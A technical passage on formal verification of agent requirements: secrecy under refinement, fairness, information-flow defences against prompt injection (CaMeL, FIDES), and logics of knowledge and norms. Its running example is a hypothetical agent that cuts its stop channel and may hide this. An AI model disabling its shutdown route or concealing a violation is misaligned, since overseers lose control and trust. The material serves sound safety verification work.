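Another remedy keeps the secrecy requirement and restricts what counts as a refinement. In *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, Mantel (2001) observes that the usual forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness but do not always preserve information-flow properties. Mantel proposes a collection of refinement operators, and a developer who uses only these keeps the secrecy properties already proved.

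In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic instead allow any secrecy requirements and require only that the implementation reveal no more than the specification does. After each run, the observer can conclude that a fact is true, that it is false, or nothing. The fact is secret if the observer can never conclude either, which means that for every run there is another that looks the same to the observer but differs on the fact. An implementation refines the specification if each of its runs looks the same as some specification run from which the observer could conclude at least as much.

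They give a way to prove this with two relations from the first section:

1. Every observable trace of the implementation must also be a trace of the specification.
2. The implementation must simulate the specification, with partner states agreeing on the secret facts.

Condition 2 requires a simulation in the opposite direction from ordinary refinement. If the specification keeps a fact secret after some observation, it has two runs that produce that observation, one where the fact is true and one where it is false. The simulation ensures that both runs have counterparts in the implementation, so the observer cannot determine the fact there either. An implementation that always writes h fails condition 2, because it has no counterpart to the specification's run (0,1).

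The test is stricter than the definition. An implementation that always writes 0 satisfies the definition because it reveals nothing, but it fails the test because it cannot match the specification's step that writes 1. Together, the two conditions require both systems to have the same observable traces, which leaves a programmer little room to resolve free choices.

Alur and colleagues also prove that the μ-calculus, a logic that includes CTL and LTL, cannot express their general notion of secrecy, because it requires comparing all branches of the tree at the same depth. Standard model checkers therefore cannot check such secrecy directly. They can still check the two relations, so an engineer can transfer secrecy from a specification to an implementation without a tool that checks secrecy itself.

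Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* applies a similar idea to sequential programs by dividing their state into visible and hidden parts. Refinement must preserve both the program's function and the observer's ignorance of the hidden part. More detailed implementations can cause further problems by adding variables that the specification lacks. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) studies refinements in which such variables give observers new information or open side channels. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) addresses the paradox when adding refinement to a framework for proving security against insiders.

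### Checking "exists" requirements as a game

A tool can verify an "exists" requirement directly on the complete system if that system is small enough. Checking a "for all" requirement takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. A single switch from "for all" to "exists" makes the problem PSPACE-complete in the size of the system, and Finkbeiner reports that each further switch adds another exponential to the complexity. The original algorithm has to construct an automaton for the complement of the system's behaviour. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) describes this construction as completely impractical for realistic systems.

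Coenen and colleagues treat ∀π ∃π′. ψ as a game. One player builds π, a run of the system, one step at a time, and the other responds to each step with a step of π′. If the second player has a strategy that always makes ψ true, the requirement holds. When an engineer supplies the strategy, their tool only has to check a "for all" requirement. The tool can also search for a strategy itself.

The second player may lose the game even though the requirement is true. Suppose every run must have a partner with the opposite secret h and the same output l. If h is 0, the agent chooses l at the last moment. If h is 1, it chooses l earlier, by entering one of two hidden modes. All four pairs (h, l) are possible, so every run has a partner. But the first player can take h = 0 and wait. The second player must then take h = 1 and enter a mode, which fixes its output, and the first player chooses the other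 one.

To fix this, Coenen and colleagues add prophecy variables, which reveal facts about the rest of π without changing what the system can do. If a variable gives the output at the start, the second player can enter the right mode. Finkbeiner reports that later work used prophecy variables to make the method complete, and extended it from finite hardware designs to software with infinitely many states.

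The game also shows that abstract models are safe to use if the first player moves in an over-approximation, which contains every run that needs a partner, and the second moves in an under-approximation, which contains only runs that exist. In the example of the leaking log, the first player has all four (secret, output) pairs and the second has only (0,0) and (1,1). The second player has no pair with secret 0 and output 1, so the checker no longer issues the false certificate.

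### Equal treatment and equal rates

Fairness here means equal treatment of people, not the assumption about schedulers used in earlier sections. Suppose an agent decides loan applications, and changing only an applicant's group must not change the decision. This requirement has the form of observational determinism, with the group as the secret. A system that meets it still does so after runs are removed, and two decisions can refute it. The agent can still use a substitute for the group, such as a postcode, because the requirement compares only applicants with the same postcode.

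The requirement to treat similar people similarly also compares pairs of runs, but it needs a measure of similarity. Coenen and colleagues give a formula called robust cleanness, which allows outputs to differ by more than a set threshold only after inputs have differed by more than a second threshold. They intended it to detect software that behaves differently under slightly changed conditions, but it also fits loan decisions. If the agent is deterministic, a "for all" formula about two runs is enough. Coenen and colleagues' version allows free choices, so it requires that a third run exist with the input of one of the two runs and an output close to that of the other. It therefore loses the protection against abstraction that the two-run formula has.

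Even the simpler formula can produce false alarms. If the abstract model merges all middle incomes, and the agent approves some middle-income applicants and refuses others, the model allows both decisions for any middle income. Two applicants with the same income then appear to receive different treatment.

Symmetry between clients is also an "exists" requirement. As Finkbeiner and Hahn describe it, if one run serves the clients in some order, then for every other order there must be a run that serves them in that order. A specification that lets either of two clients go first satisfies this. An implementation that always serves the same client first has only runs that the specification allows, but it is not symmetric, so the refinement paradox applies to fairness as well as secrecy.

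Whether approval rates are equal across groups depends on probabilities, which a plain set of traces does not contain. Suppose the agent can approve or refuse applicants from either group A or group B. The set of traces is the same whether it approves half of each group or 90% of A and 10% of B. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities in HyperLTL to future work, and Finkbeiner's survey discusses later probabilistic extensions. Clarkson and Schneider had already shown how to encode a probabilistic system as a set of traces by recording the probabilities in the states. With that encoding, equal approval rates are also a hyperproperty, but the modeller has to supply the probabilities.

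A system that meets a requirement on an average may violate it once some runs are removed. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a service's mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. If the possible times are 0.4, 0.5 and 1.8 seconds, the mean, counting each equally, is 0.9. Without the fastest run it is 1.15. An over-approximation may add fast runs that the real service lacks, and so meet the requirement when the service does not. For approval rates, a sound abstract model has to give bounds. If the bounds are 58% to 62% for A and 59% to 63% for B, the real rates differ by at most five percentage points.

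Neither kind of fairness implies the other. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B earn more than a threshold. An agent that approves exactly these applicants treats people with the same income alike, but it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. An agent that approves the first 60 names in alphabetical order from each group has equal approval rates, but may treat two people with the same income differently. Someone therefore has to decide which requirement fits the purpose before verifying it.

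### Tracking labels in LLM agents

Developers can avoid comparing runs by attaching a label to each piece of data. In the simplest scheme, a value is secret or public, and anything computed from a secret value becomes secret. The agent may not send secret values to public destinations. This ban is a safety property of single runs, so a halting monitor can enforce it. A proof on an over-approximating model also carries over if the model tracks the labels correctly. An implementation that writes h to the public log violates the ban, even if another run could have written the same bit.

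The ban is stricter than secrecy if the labels follow every way one value can influence another. An agent that computes h − h always gets 0, but the monitor blocks the result because it carries a secret label. If the labels follow only direct copying, an agent can obey the ban and still leak secret information. A program that writes 1 when h is 0, and 0 otherwise, reveals whether h is 0 without copying it. To prevent this, the tracker must also label values whose computation depends on a secret condition.

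Precise tracking is difficult with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. A cautious tracker therefore labels everything a model writes as secret once the model has read one secret message. The same problem arises with untrusted text, which may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted for the agent to follow. Here the untrusted text replaces the secret, and the agent's tool calls replace the public output.

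Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, present CaMeL, a system that keeps such text away from the planning model. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. Text in an email can therefore change a value but not add a step to the program.

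On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. Tasks such as "do what the email says" are inherently hard for this design because the planning model cannot read the instructions they depend on.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible planner that can decide its next step after each tool result, while CaMeL writes its program in advance. FIDES tracks the secrecy and trustworthiness of data with labels, and can store a tool's result in a variable so that the planning model does not see the content. If the planner has to look inside a variable, its context takes on the variable's label, and the monitor may then refuse later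 tool calls.

These guarantees cover only the flows that the system tracks, so they do not amount to observational determinism. For example, a program might request a public web page once for each unit of a private number. The requests contain nothing private, but the page's owner can learn the number by counting them. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels values according to the branches and loops they depend on. This closes some of these channels, but it can make the monitor block more calls that are harmless.

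## Requirements on what the agent or its operator knows

Secrecy concerns what an observer can work out from a log. On a broader view, many other safety requirements also concern information. For example, an agent should delete files only if it knows it has permission, and an operator should be able to tell whether the stop channel works. People who hold this view write such requirements with a knowledge operator, K, where K_i p means that i knows p. Below, a is the agent and o is the operator.

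| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes only if it knows it is authorised. | AG (deletes → K_a authorised) |
| The operator can always tell whether the stop channel works. | AG (K_o live ∨ K_o ¬live) |
| The agent never learns the secret bit h. | AG (¬K_a h ∧ ¬K_a ¬h) |

An over-approximating model can certify that somebody knows a fact, but it cannot certify that somebody does not know it.

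### Interpreted systems

An interpreted system gives each party a local state, which contains all the information that party has. A global state combines these local states, usually with one for the environment, which holds whatever no party sees. The survey *Logic Column 19* (2007) credits the model to independent work by Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi made it standard with their book *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995).

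Two reachable global states look alike to agent i if i has the same local state in both. K_i p, meaning "i knows p", is true at a reachable state s if p is true at every reachable state that looks like s to i. Since s looks like itself, no agent can know something false. Because only reachable states count, i can rule out situations that never arise, as if it knew all the rules of the system.

The knowledge operator K therefore compares runs, as secrecy requirements do. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) translate every formula with K into a logic with quantifiers over paths, provided that observers notice each time step.

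Adding the knowledge operator K to a requirement on an agent's own actions may not strengthen it. In an interpreted system, the moves open to an agent depend only on its local state. Suppose a state is labelled "deletes" when deletion is one of those moves, and AG (deletes → authorised) is true. If the agent can delete at s, it can also delete at every reachable state it cannot distinguish from s. It is authorised in all of those states, so at s it knows that it is authorised. An agent that deletes on a lucky guess violates even the formula without K, because in some other run it can delete on the same evidence without permission.

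The operator's requirement does not simplify this way, because the channel can fail without changing what the operator sees. Showing a violation takes two runs that look the same to the operator, one in which the channel is live and one in which it is not.

### An operator who sees only the number of files

Suppose the operator of the file-deleting agent has a display that shows the number of files left and goes blank when the agent is off.

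| Display | Possible states | Does the operator know whether the channel is live? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3L | yes |
| 2 | 2L | yes |
| 1 | 1L, 1D | no |
| 0 | 0L, 0D | no |

The display does not show whether the channel is live, but at 3 and 2 the operator knows that it is because the agent cannot reach 3D or 2D. At 1, the channel could be live or dead. EF off is true at 1L and false at 1D, so the operator does not know whether shutdown is still possible. Pressing stop would reveal this, but it would also end the task if the channel were live.

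Knowledge also depends on what the operator remembers. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) distinguishes observers who have only the current observation, those who also have a clock, and those who remember everything they have seen. Here, memory and a clock do not help the operator tell the two runs apart, because both show 3, 2, 1, 0 at the same times.

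A clock or a memory of earlier numbers would help if killing the channel took an extra step during which the display stayed at 2. The display would then show 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 with a live channel and 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 with a dead one. An operator who saw only the current number still could not tell from a 1 whether the channel was live. An operator with a clock could, because the 1 appears after two steps with a live channel and after three with a dead one. Once both runs have reached 0, the clock no longer helps, and only an operator who remembers the earlier numbers can tell. A modeller who overestimates the operator's memory will therefore overstate what the operator knows.

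### Why "knows" survives extra behaviour

K_i quantifies over all reachable states that look the same to i, much as A quantifies over all runs. Extra reachable states can only add to the states i cannot tell apart, so they can make i lose knowledge of a basic fact but cannot make i gain it.

To carry knowledge from an abstract model to the real system, a simulation needs a fourth condition besides the three in the first section:

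4. if s and a are partners and s looks like t to i, then a looks like some partner b of t to i.

The abstract model must preserve every pair of situations that the observer cannot tell apart. Cohen, Dam and colleagues prove in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (2009) that every universal requirement then carries over, even if it contains K, as long as no K is negated. For the induction step for K, suppose K_i φ is true at a, and let t be any state that looks like s to i. Condition 4 gives a partner b of t that looks like a to i, so φ is true at b. By induction φ is true at t, and since t was arbitrary, K_i φ is true at s.

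An engineer can break this condition by accident. The model with the three states "live", "dead" and "off" gave the right answer for AG EF off. If the engineer assumes that the operator can tell these states apart, the model also satisfies the requirement that the operator always knows whether the channel is live. But the operator can't tell 1L from 1D, so "live" and "dead" must look the same to the operator in the model. With that correction, the model no longer satisfies the requirement.

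The corrected model leaves out some of what the operator knows, because "live" also stands for 3L, where the operator knows the channel is live. Splitting "live" by whether more than one file is left restores that knowledge. The only states the operator can't tell apart are now the live and dead states with at most one file left. This four-state model certifies that the operator knows the channel is live while more than one file is left, whether the agent starts with three files or thirty million.

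An under-approximation can falsely certify that the operator knows something. If the modeller overlooks the step 2L → 1D, the operator seems able to work out the exact state from the display, since 1 can then only mean 1L.

Whether abstraction can certify a knowledge requirement also depends on what the agent or operator is supposed to know. The abstract model with the states "work", "done" and "off" wrongly satisfies AG EF off. It also wrongly satisfies AG K_o EF off, "the operator always knows that shutdown is possible", because of the EF rather than the K.

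### A card game and a transmission protocol

Cohen and colleagues satisfy condition 4 by merging each party's local states separately. If a party has the same local state in two situations, it also has the same merged local state in both, so it still cannot tell them apart.

Cohen and colleagues' first example is a card game. Two players, A and B, each receive nine cards from a deck of ten red and ten black cards. In each of nine rounds, both play a card. Red beats black, and within a colour the higher number wins. The requirement is that if B holds only red cards, B knows that B will win and knows that A knows this. The full game has about 3 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. Dropping the numbers on the cards and the players' memory of earlier rounds leaves about 5 million states, which a checker can handle. Cohen and colleagues calculate these sizes but do not report running a checker.

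The same abstraction fails to certify that a player B who starts with only red cards will eventually know that B has won. In the real game, B does come to know this, because players remember every round. In the abstract game, B ends with an empty hand and no memory, so B cannot tell a win from a loss. As with the requirements on runs, this failure is a false alarm, and an engineer can remove it by keeping more of the players' memory in the abstraction.

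The other example is a protocol for an unreliable channel. The sender repeats a value until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver sends one once it has the value. The requirement is that after an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the value. For any chosen value d, Cohen and colleagues merge all the other values into "not d", which reduces the protocol to one that transmits a single bit. One check of this one-bit protocol covers sets of values of any size. They could not merge all the values into one, because the requirement mentions the value, which the abstract model would then no longer represent.

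An operator who sends an agent one of many possible commands needs the same guarantee. If the agent's acknowledgement is the operator's only evidence of receipt, the protocol must ensure that the agent never acknowledges a command it has not received.

### Why "does not know" can fail

The formula ¬K_i p requires a reachable state that i cannot distinguish from the actual one and in which p is false. An over-approximation may contain such a state even when the real system does not.

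Suppose the owner wants to hide from anyone watching the display that the agent has killed its channel. The seven-state model keeps this secret, because the display can show either 1 or 0 while the channel is live. But if the real agent always kills its channel at 2L, the channel is dead whenever the display shows 1. The model still over-approximates this agent, so the checker still confirms that the viewer cannot know the channel is dead. This is the refinement paradox of the previous section, stated in terms of knowledge.

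*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2014) describes this problem in a system for reviewing conference papers. Committee members can see how many papers each reviewer has been assigned. They can also see which papers these are, except for their own submissions. If Alice has submitted a paper and can see only four of a colleague's five assigned papers, she can infer that the fifth is hers. Two earlier verification tools reported no leak because they modelled people as knowing only what they had permission to read. With the knowledge operator K, the checker finds the leak and returns the sequence of actions that leads to it.

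Koleini and colleagues identify two reasons why ¬K_i φ may hold in an abstract model but not in the real system. The abstract state that looks the same to the observer as the actual state may have no real counterpart that is reachable and also looks the same. Even if it has one, φ may be true in that counterpart, unless φ contains only basic facts. As with AG EF off, a false confirmation gives the refinement procedure no counterexample to work from, so their tool asks the user which hidden parts of the observer's local state to restore, then checks again. It stops when it finds a real leak or has restored everything relevant.

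| Requirement checked | Full model | With abstraction | Rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author does not know who reviews their paper. | 6,576.5 s | 148.3 s | 7 |
| An author knows who reviews their paper. | 6,546.4 s | 174.1 s | 12 |

Both checks cover the period after all papers have reviewers. The tool achieved the saving for "does not know" on a system that leaked information. If the system had been secure, the tool would have had to restore every relevant part of the author's local state before it could confirm this.

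Jamroga and colleagues (2023) criticise many earlier abstraction methods for multi-agent systems because these methods must first generate the full concrete model. The criticism applies to the method of Koleini and colleagues, who report that generating that model took much of the running time, while the final abstract check usually took less than 10 milliseconds. It applies less well to the card game, where Cohen and colleagues wrote the abstract players directly from the rules.

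Ignorance does carry over if the two models match in both directions. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (2010) uses a bisimulation of this kind, which preserves every formula of the logic of knowledge, for protocols that let a group member send a message anonymously. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, instead add a third truth value for formulas that the abstract model doesn't settle as true or false. Checking such a model takes polynomial time.

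### Replacing knowledge with a test

A knowledge-based program contains instructions such as "if you know that you are in the goal region, halt". A computer cannot run this instruction until someone finds a condition on the local state that shows when the agent knows it is in the goal region. Finding that condition can take a great deal of computation, and the condition depends on the whole program because the program affects which situations are reachable.

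*A Program Refinement Framework Supporting Reasoning about Knowledge and Time* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 2000) builds its theory on local propositions, which are conditions an agent can evaluate from its local state alone. An agent knows φ exactly when some local proposition is true now and φ is true wherever that proposition is true. A programmer can start from a specification that requires only that some local test be used, and choose the test later. The test must be sound, meaning it passes only when φ is true, but it may fail in some cases where the agent knows φ.

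Their example is a robot in a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, which has to stop at 2, 3 or 4. The surroundings push it forward one position at a time, at moments it does not control, and its sensor may be off by one. They derive the program "wait while the reading is at most 2, then halt". A reading above 2 means the robot is at 2 or beyond. At position 4 the reading is at least 3, so the robot never gets past 4.

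This example also shows how extra behaviour in a model destroys knowledge. A reading of 4 is compatible with positions 3, 4 and 5. Under the derived program the robot never reaches 5, so at a reading of 4 it knows that it is in the goal region. In a model where the robot may ignore its sensor and keep moving, it can reach 5, so it no longer knows this at a reading of 4. A cautious programmer might then make the robot halt only at a reading of 3, which is safe in either model. But the sensor may skip 3, and the robot would then roll past the goal.

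Engelhardt and colleagues also require the program to use the same test in every run. Otherwise a programmer could choose a test that always passes for one run and one that always fails for another, and the program's behavior would in effect depend on facts the agent cannot observe.

### Ascribed knowledge and learned agents

The main objection to this approach is that the modeller ascribes knowledge to the agent without checking what it has concluded. The modeller decides what belongs in the local state and which situations are reachable, and the definition of K then determines what the agent knows. The definition also assumes perfect reasoning, since an agent that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Cohen and colleagues read K_i more modestly, as meaning that i "has the information to conclude" something. A person may have the information and never draw the conclusion,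 and a language model may have an instruction in its context and fail to act on it.

How much this matters depends on the requirement. The effect of perfect reasoning is the opposite of the effect of over-approximation:

| Claim | Assuming perfect reasoning | Adding behaviour to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows p. | may overstate what a real operator works out | can only understate it |
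| The agent does not know p. | is the cautious assumption | may hide a leak |

If a perfect reasoner could not deduce the secret, a real agent can't either. This argument requires a complete local state, which for a language model includes its context, any files it can read and whatever it memorised in training. The agent may also be 99% confident in its guess of the secret and still count as not knowing it, because K requires certainty.

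Claims about what someone knows need more support. When the display reads 3, the operator "knows" that the channel is live only in the sense that they could infer it from which states the agent can reach, and few operators would do that. If the operator needs to know this, the designer should add an indicator that shows directly whether the channel is live.

Defenders of K can reply that K is most useful for a learned agent when the agent turns out not to know. Suppose the file-deleting agent gets its permissions by email, and an attacker can send a message identical to the owner's approval. The agent then has the same local state whether the owner or the attacker sent the message. However well it reasons, it does not know that it has permission, and if it deletes files in response to such a message, it can also do so without permission. Better training cannot fix this, so the owner needs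 a way to give approval that nobody else can imitate.

Once such a channel exists, a developer can apply the idea of a sound test by having ordinary software outside the language model check the approval before it allows a deletion. Meeting the requirement then depends on this check and on the channel, so nobody has to establish what the language model has concluded. However, the check may block a deletion that the owner approved in some other way. All the case studies above concern systems with explicit rules. For a learned agent, somebody still has to justify the model of its surroundings, because a forged approval that the modeller never considered would make the agent appear to know that the owner had approved.

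## Requirements as norms: obligation, permission and repair

An operator who bans an agent from cutting its stop channel also needs to specify what the agent should do if it cuts the channel anyway. The formula AG ¬cut does not specify this. Once the agent cuts the channel, the formula is false and stays false whether the agent reports the damage or hides it. On another view, requirements on agents are norms, which an agent can break and which should specify what follows if it does. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, points out that breaking a norm, unlike breaking other constraints, does not produce an inconsistency. It puts the system in an illegal state, and a later act may compensate for this, making the outcome acceptable but less good than compliance.

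The file-deleting agent needs a small extension to illustrate this. After it kills the channel in the step 2L → 1D, it deletes its last file and either reports the damage in the same step or stays silent. The state 0D therefore splits into 0R (reported) and 0S (silent), each with a loop. The label "cut" is true only in 1D, right after the agent has killed the channel. The operator sets two rules:

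- Do not cut the stop channel.
- If you have cut it, report this in the next step.

These rules forbid the steps 2L → 1D and 1D → 0S and allow all others.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard version, each possible world has a set of ideal alternatives. Oφ, "φ is obligatory", is true at a world if φ is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and Pφ, "φ is permitted", if φ is true in at least one. A prohibition of φ is the obligation O¬φ, so Pφ is equivalent to ¬O¬φ. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) extends this semantics with operators for time.

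Every world has at least one ideal alternative, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and Oφ and O¬φ are never both true. But a world need not be one of its own ideal alternatives, so the logic can represent a broken norm as a world where Oφ is true and φ is false.

### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when somebody has broken another norm. Let c mean that the agent cuts the channel, and let r mean that it reports a cut.

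| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent ought not to cut the channel. | O¬c |
| It ought to be that if the agent does not cut the channel, it does not report a cut. | O(¬c → ¬r) |
| If the agent cuts the channel, it ought to report this. | c → Or |
| The agent cuts the channel. | c |

These sentences are consistent in English, and none follows from the others, but the formulas are inconsistent. In every ideal alternative the agent does not cut the channel, and therefore does not report a cut, so O¬r is true. The last two formulas, however, imply Or.

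Rewriting the third sentence as O(c → r) removes the contradiction, but this formula already follows from O¬c, because "if c then r" is true in any world where the agent doesn't cut the channel. O(c → ¬r), "if the agent cuts the channel, it ought to hide this", follows in the same way. Rewriting the second sentence as ¬c → O¬r also removes the contradiction, but that formula follows from c alone, whatever the agent ought to report.

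The two obligations in this example are consistent because they apply at different times. The agent ought not to cut the channel at 2L, but if it does, it ought to report the cut one step later, at 1D. By then the cut is in the past, so every alternative still open includes it, and the best of them include a report.

Temporal order cannot separate the violation from the repair in a rule such as "do not email the customer list, but if you do, encrypt it", because both happen in the same step. Logicians therefore also use conditional obligations, written O(r | c), which are true if r holds in the best of the worlds where c holds. This requires ranking the imperfect worlds, not just separating them from the ideal ones.

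Governatori adds that some repairs should depend on whether a norm was violated. The rule "If the channel is cut, report it" applies even when the operator has ordered the cut for maintenance, whereas a compensatory obligation arises only if cutting the channel broke a norm.

### Violation states, deadlines and correct functioning

In 1988, John-Jules Meyer reduced deontic logic to a logic of actions by labelling some states as violations. An action is forbidden if every way of performing it leads to such a state, and permitted if some way does not. In the example, 1D and 0S are violation states. The agent ought not to cut the channel at 2L or stay silent at 1D. These two norms do not conflict because they apply to different states.

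*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) labels steps instead of states because norms constrain behaviour. At 0S, a silent agent would be in violation forever if states were labelled, but with labels on steps it commits one violation when it fails to report.

Norms often have deadlines. In 2004, Jan Broersen and colleagues defined obligations with deadlines using a branching-time logic and a violation label. The obligation to achieve p before d is in force if, on every run, any state where d arrives before p has been achieved carries the violation label. As a side effect, anything certain to happen before the deadline counts as obligatory. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes logics in which an obligation persists from state to state until somebody discharges it. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) extends the temporal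 logic CTL* with deadlines and conditions for violation, repair and punishment, so that one norm can refer to the violation of another.

Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot added norms to the interpreted systems of the previous section. In their deontic interpreted systems, each agent's local states are either correct or faulty, and O_i φ is true if φ holds in every global state where agent i functions correctly. O_i φ therefore has the same truth value before and after a violation, so O_i cannot by itself express what the agent should do next.

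A second modal operator describes what one agent knows on the assumption that another functions correctly. For example, an operator whose display shows one file left cannot tell 1L from 1D. If 1D counts as faulty, the operator knows, on the assumption that the agent has functioned correctly, that the channel is live.

### Obligation as a claim about compliant runs

In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues introduce normative temporal logic, which applies the same idea to whole runs. A normative system N is a set of forbidden steps, and a run complies with N if it contains none of them. O_N replaces the quantifier A and means "on every compliant run from here", while P_N replaces E and means "on at least one compliant run from here". If N forbids nothing, O_N and P_N are the ordinary A and E.

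| Formula | Where | Truth value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| O_N G ¬cut | 3L | true | No compliant run contains the cut. |
| P_N F off | 3L | true | The operator may switch the agent off. |
| P_N F off | 1D | false | No run from 1D reaches off. |
| O_N X reported | 1D | true | Only the step to 0R complies. |
| AX reported | 1D | false | The agent can stay silent. |

The last two rows separate what the rules require from what the agent does. O_N X reported is true even of an agent that never reports anything. Formulas with O_N are therefore useful for checking whether a set of rules would achieve its purpose if everybody followed it. To show that the agent follows the rules, a checker has to show that no run contains a forbidden step.

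The repair rule also needs to quantify over all runs, including those that break the first rule. AG (cut → O_N X reported) does this, so it tests what the rules require after a cut. O_N G (cut → O_N X reported) covers only compliant runs, which never cut the channel, so it is true whatever the rules require after a cut.

A normative system must allow at least one step in every state, which guarantees that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If the agent can send reports only through the stop channel, it cannot report after a cut. The second rule then forbids every step from 1D, so the operator has to write a repair the agent can carry out.

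### When only some agents comply

With several agents, the effect of a norm can depend on who follows it. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, four conference guests share one printer, two scanners and three computers:

| Guest | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and computer |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and computer |
| d | scanner |

Under the norm, a guest who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn. The goal is that every guest repeatedly gets everything they need. If guest a ignores the norm, a can keep the printer forever, and then b never finishes. The goal can also fail if only a and b comply, because c and d may each keep a scanner. The goal is guaranteed if a, b and at least one of c and d comply.

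When more agents comply, more steps are removed from the system. Universal requirements that held before still hold, but existential ones may not, so Ågotnes and colleagues find that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a group's compliance is enough whatever the others do. For universal goals, it is enough to check the case where only the group complies. A shutdown requirement such as AG EF off may depend on someone being willing to break the rules, because the only path to off from some state may include a forbidden step, such as overriding another user's lock.

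### Why an abstract model needs two labels

An over-approximating model can certify an obligation if every compliant concrete step has a matching compliant abstract step. The simulation argument from the first section then applies to the compliant runs.

To show that the agent never violates a norm, the abstraction must instead preserve violations. Every violating concrete step needs an abstract match that counts as violating. In the three-state model, two abstract steps have both kinds of step behind them:

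| Abstract step | Compliant steps behind it | Violating steps behind it |
|---|---|---|
| work → work | 3L→2L, 2L→1L | 2L→1D |
| work → done | 1L→0L, 1D→0R | 1D→0S |

Suppose each abstract step can have only one label. If the engineer labels these two steps compliant, the checker confirms that the agent never violates the rules, although the agent can cut the channel at 2L. If the engineer labels them violating, the only compliant step from work leads to off. The checker then confirms O_N X off, "an agent that follows the rules is off after one step", although the agent can also comply by deleting a file.

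The solution is to give each abstract step two independent labels, "may comply" and "may violate". A step gets a label if at least one concrete step it represents is of that kind, so both steps in the table get both labels. The checker uses every step labelled "may violate" when it searches for violations, and follows every step labelled "may comply" when it evaluates O_N. Both tests may produce false alarms, but neither certifies anything false.

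For the repair rule, an engineer can use a model with five states: "live", "cut", "reported", "silent" and "off". From "cut", the step to "reported" complies with the rule and the step to "silent" violates it. The checker therefore certifies AG (cut → O_N X reported), even for thirty million files. AG ranges over all the abstract steps, and O_N ranges over only those that may comply.

Permissions do not carry over, because P_N requires a compliant run and the model may contain one that the agent lacks. Suppose the rules allow an agent to delete logs but not tax records, and the abstract model treats both as "files". Deleting a file is then permitted in the model, even when only tax records remain. AG EF off does not carry over for the same reason, but a false permission has an extra danger, since an agent that relies on it will break the rules. The model can still certify prohibitions, because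 if it has no compliant run of a given kind, the agent has none either.

### Governatori's objection to temporal logic

The constructions above assume that temporal logic can express norms. Governatori questions this for linear temporal logic, using a fictional privacy act with three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Anyone who collects it illegally is excused if they destroy it before accessing it.
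- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the company for collecting it illegally, but the company never had permission to collect it. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal, and about a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori consulted agreed.

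Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never" and "permitted" as "eventually", since permission is the absence of a contrary obligation and "eventually p" is the negation of "never p". The act becomes four formulas:

1. Without a court order, either nobody collects personal information, or somebody collects it and it is later destroyed.
2. With a court order, somebody eventually collects personal information.
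3. If nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information.
4. If somebody eventually collects personal information, somebody eventually collects medical information.

The company's run satisfies all four. The third does not apply because the company did collect personal information. The formalisation therefore treats an illegal run as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They sort all runs into three classes with ordinary temporal formulas:

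| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | Nobody ever collects either kind of information without a court order. |
| weakly compliant | Somebody collects personal information without an order, but destruction always follows, and nobody collects medical information without an order. |
| violating | Somebody collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and never destroys it. |

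Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the company's run is violating. An over-approximating model can also certify that an agent has no violating runs, since this is an ordinary condition on every run.

Governatori had conceded that the paradox defeats only one formalisation, and had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that if people first work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match, they have already done the legal reasoning they wanted the logic to do. The reply leaves part of this work to people. Where the act has "unless permitted to collect personal information", the formulas have "without a court order". If a later law allows collection with the person's consent, somebody has to find and change every formula that depends on this permission.

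The reply succeeds as a defence of temporal logic as a way to check behaviour against a fixed set of rules. Governatori's objection still applies to drafting or combining rules, where the language must include permissions. Expressing a permission requires a quantifier for "some run", which linear temporal logic lacks. Normative temporal logic provides one, P_N, but an over-approximating model cannot certify requirements that use it.

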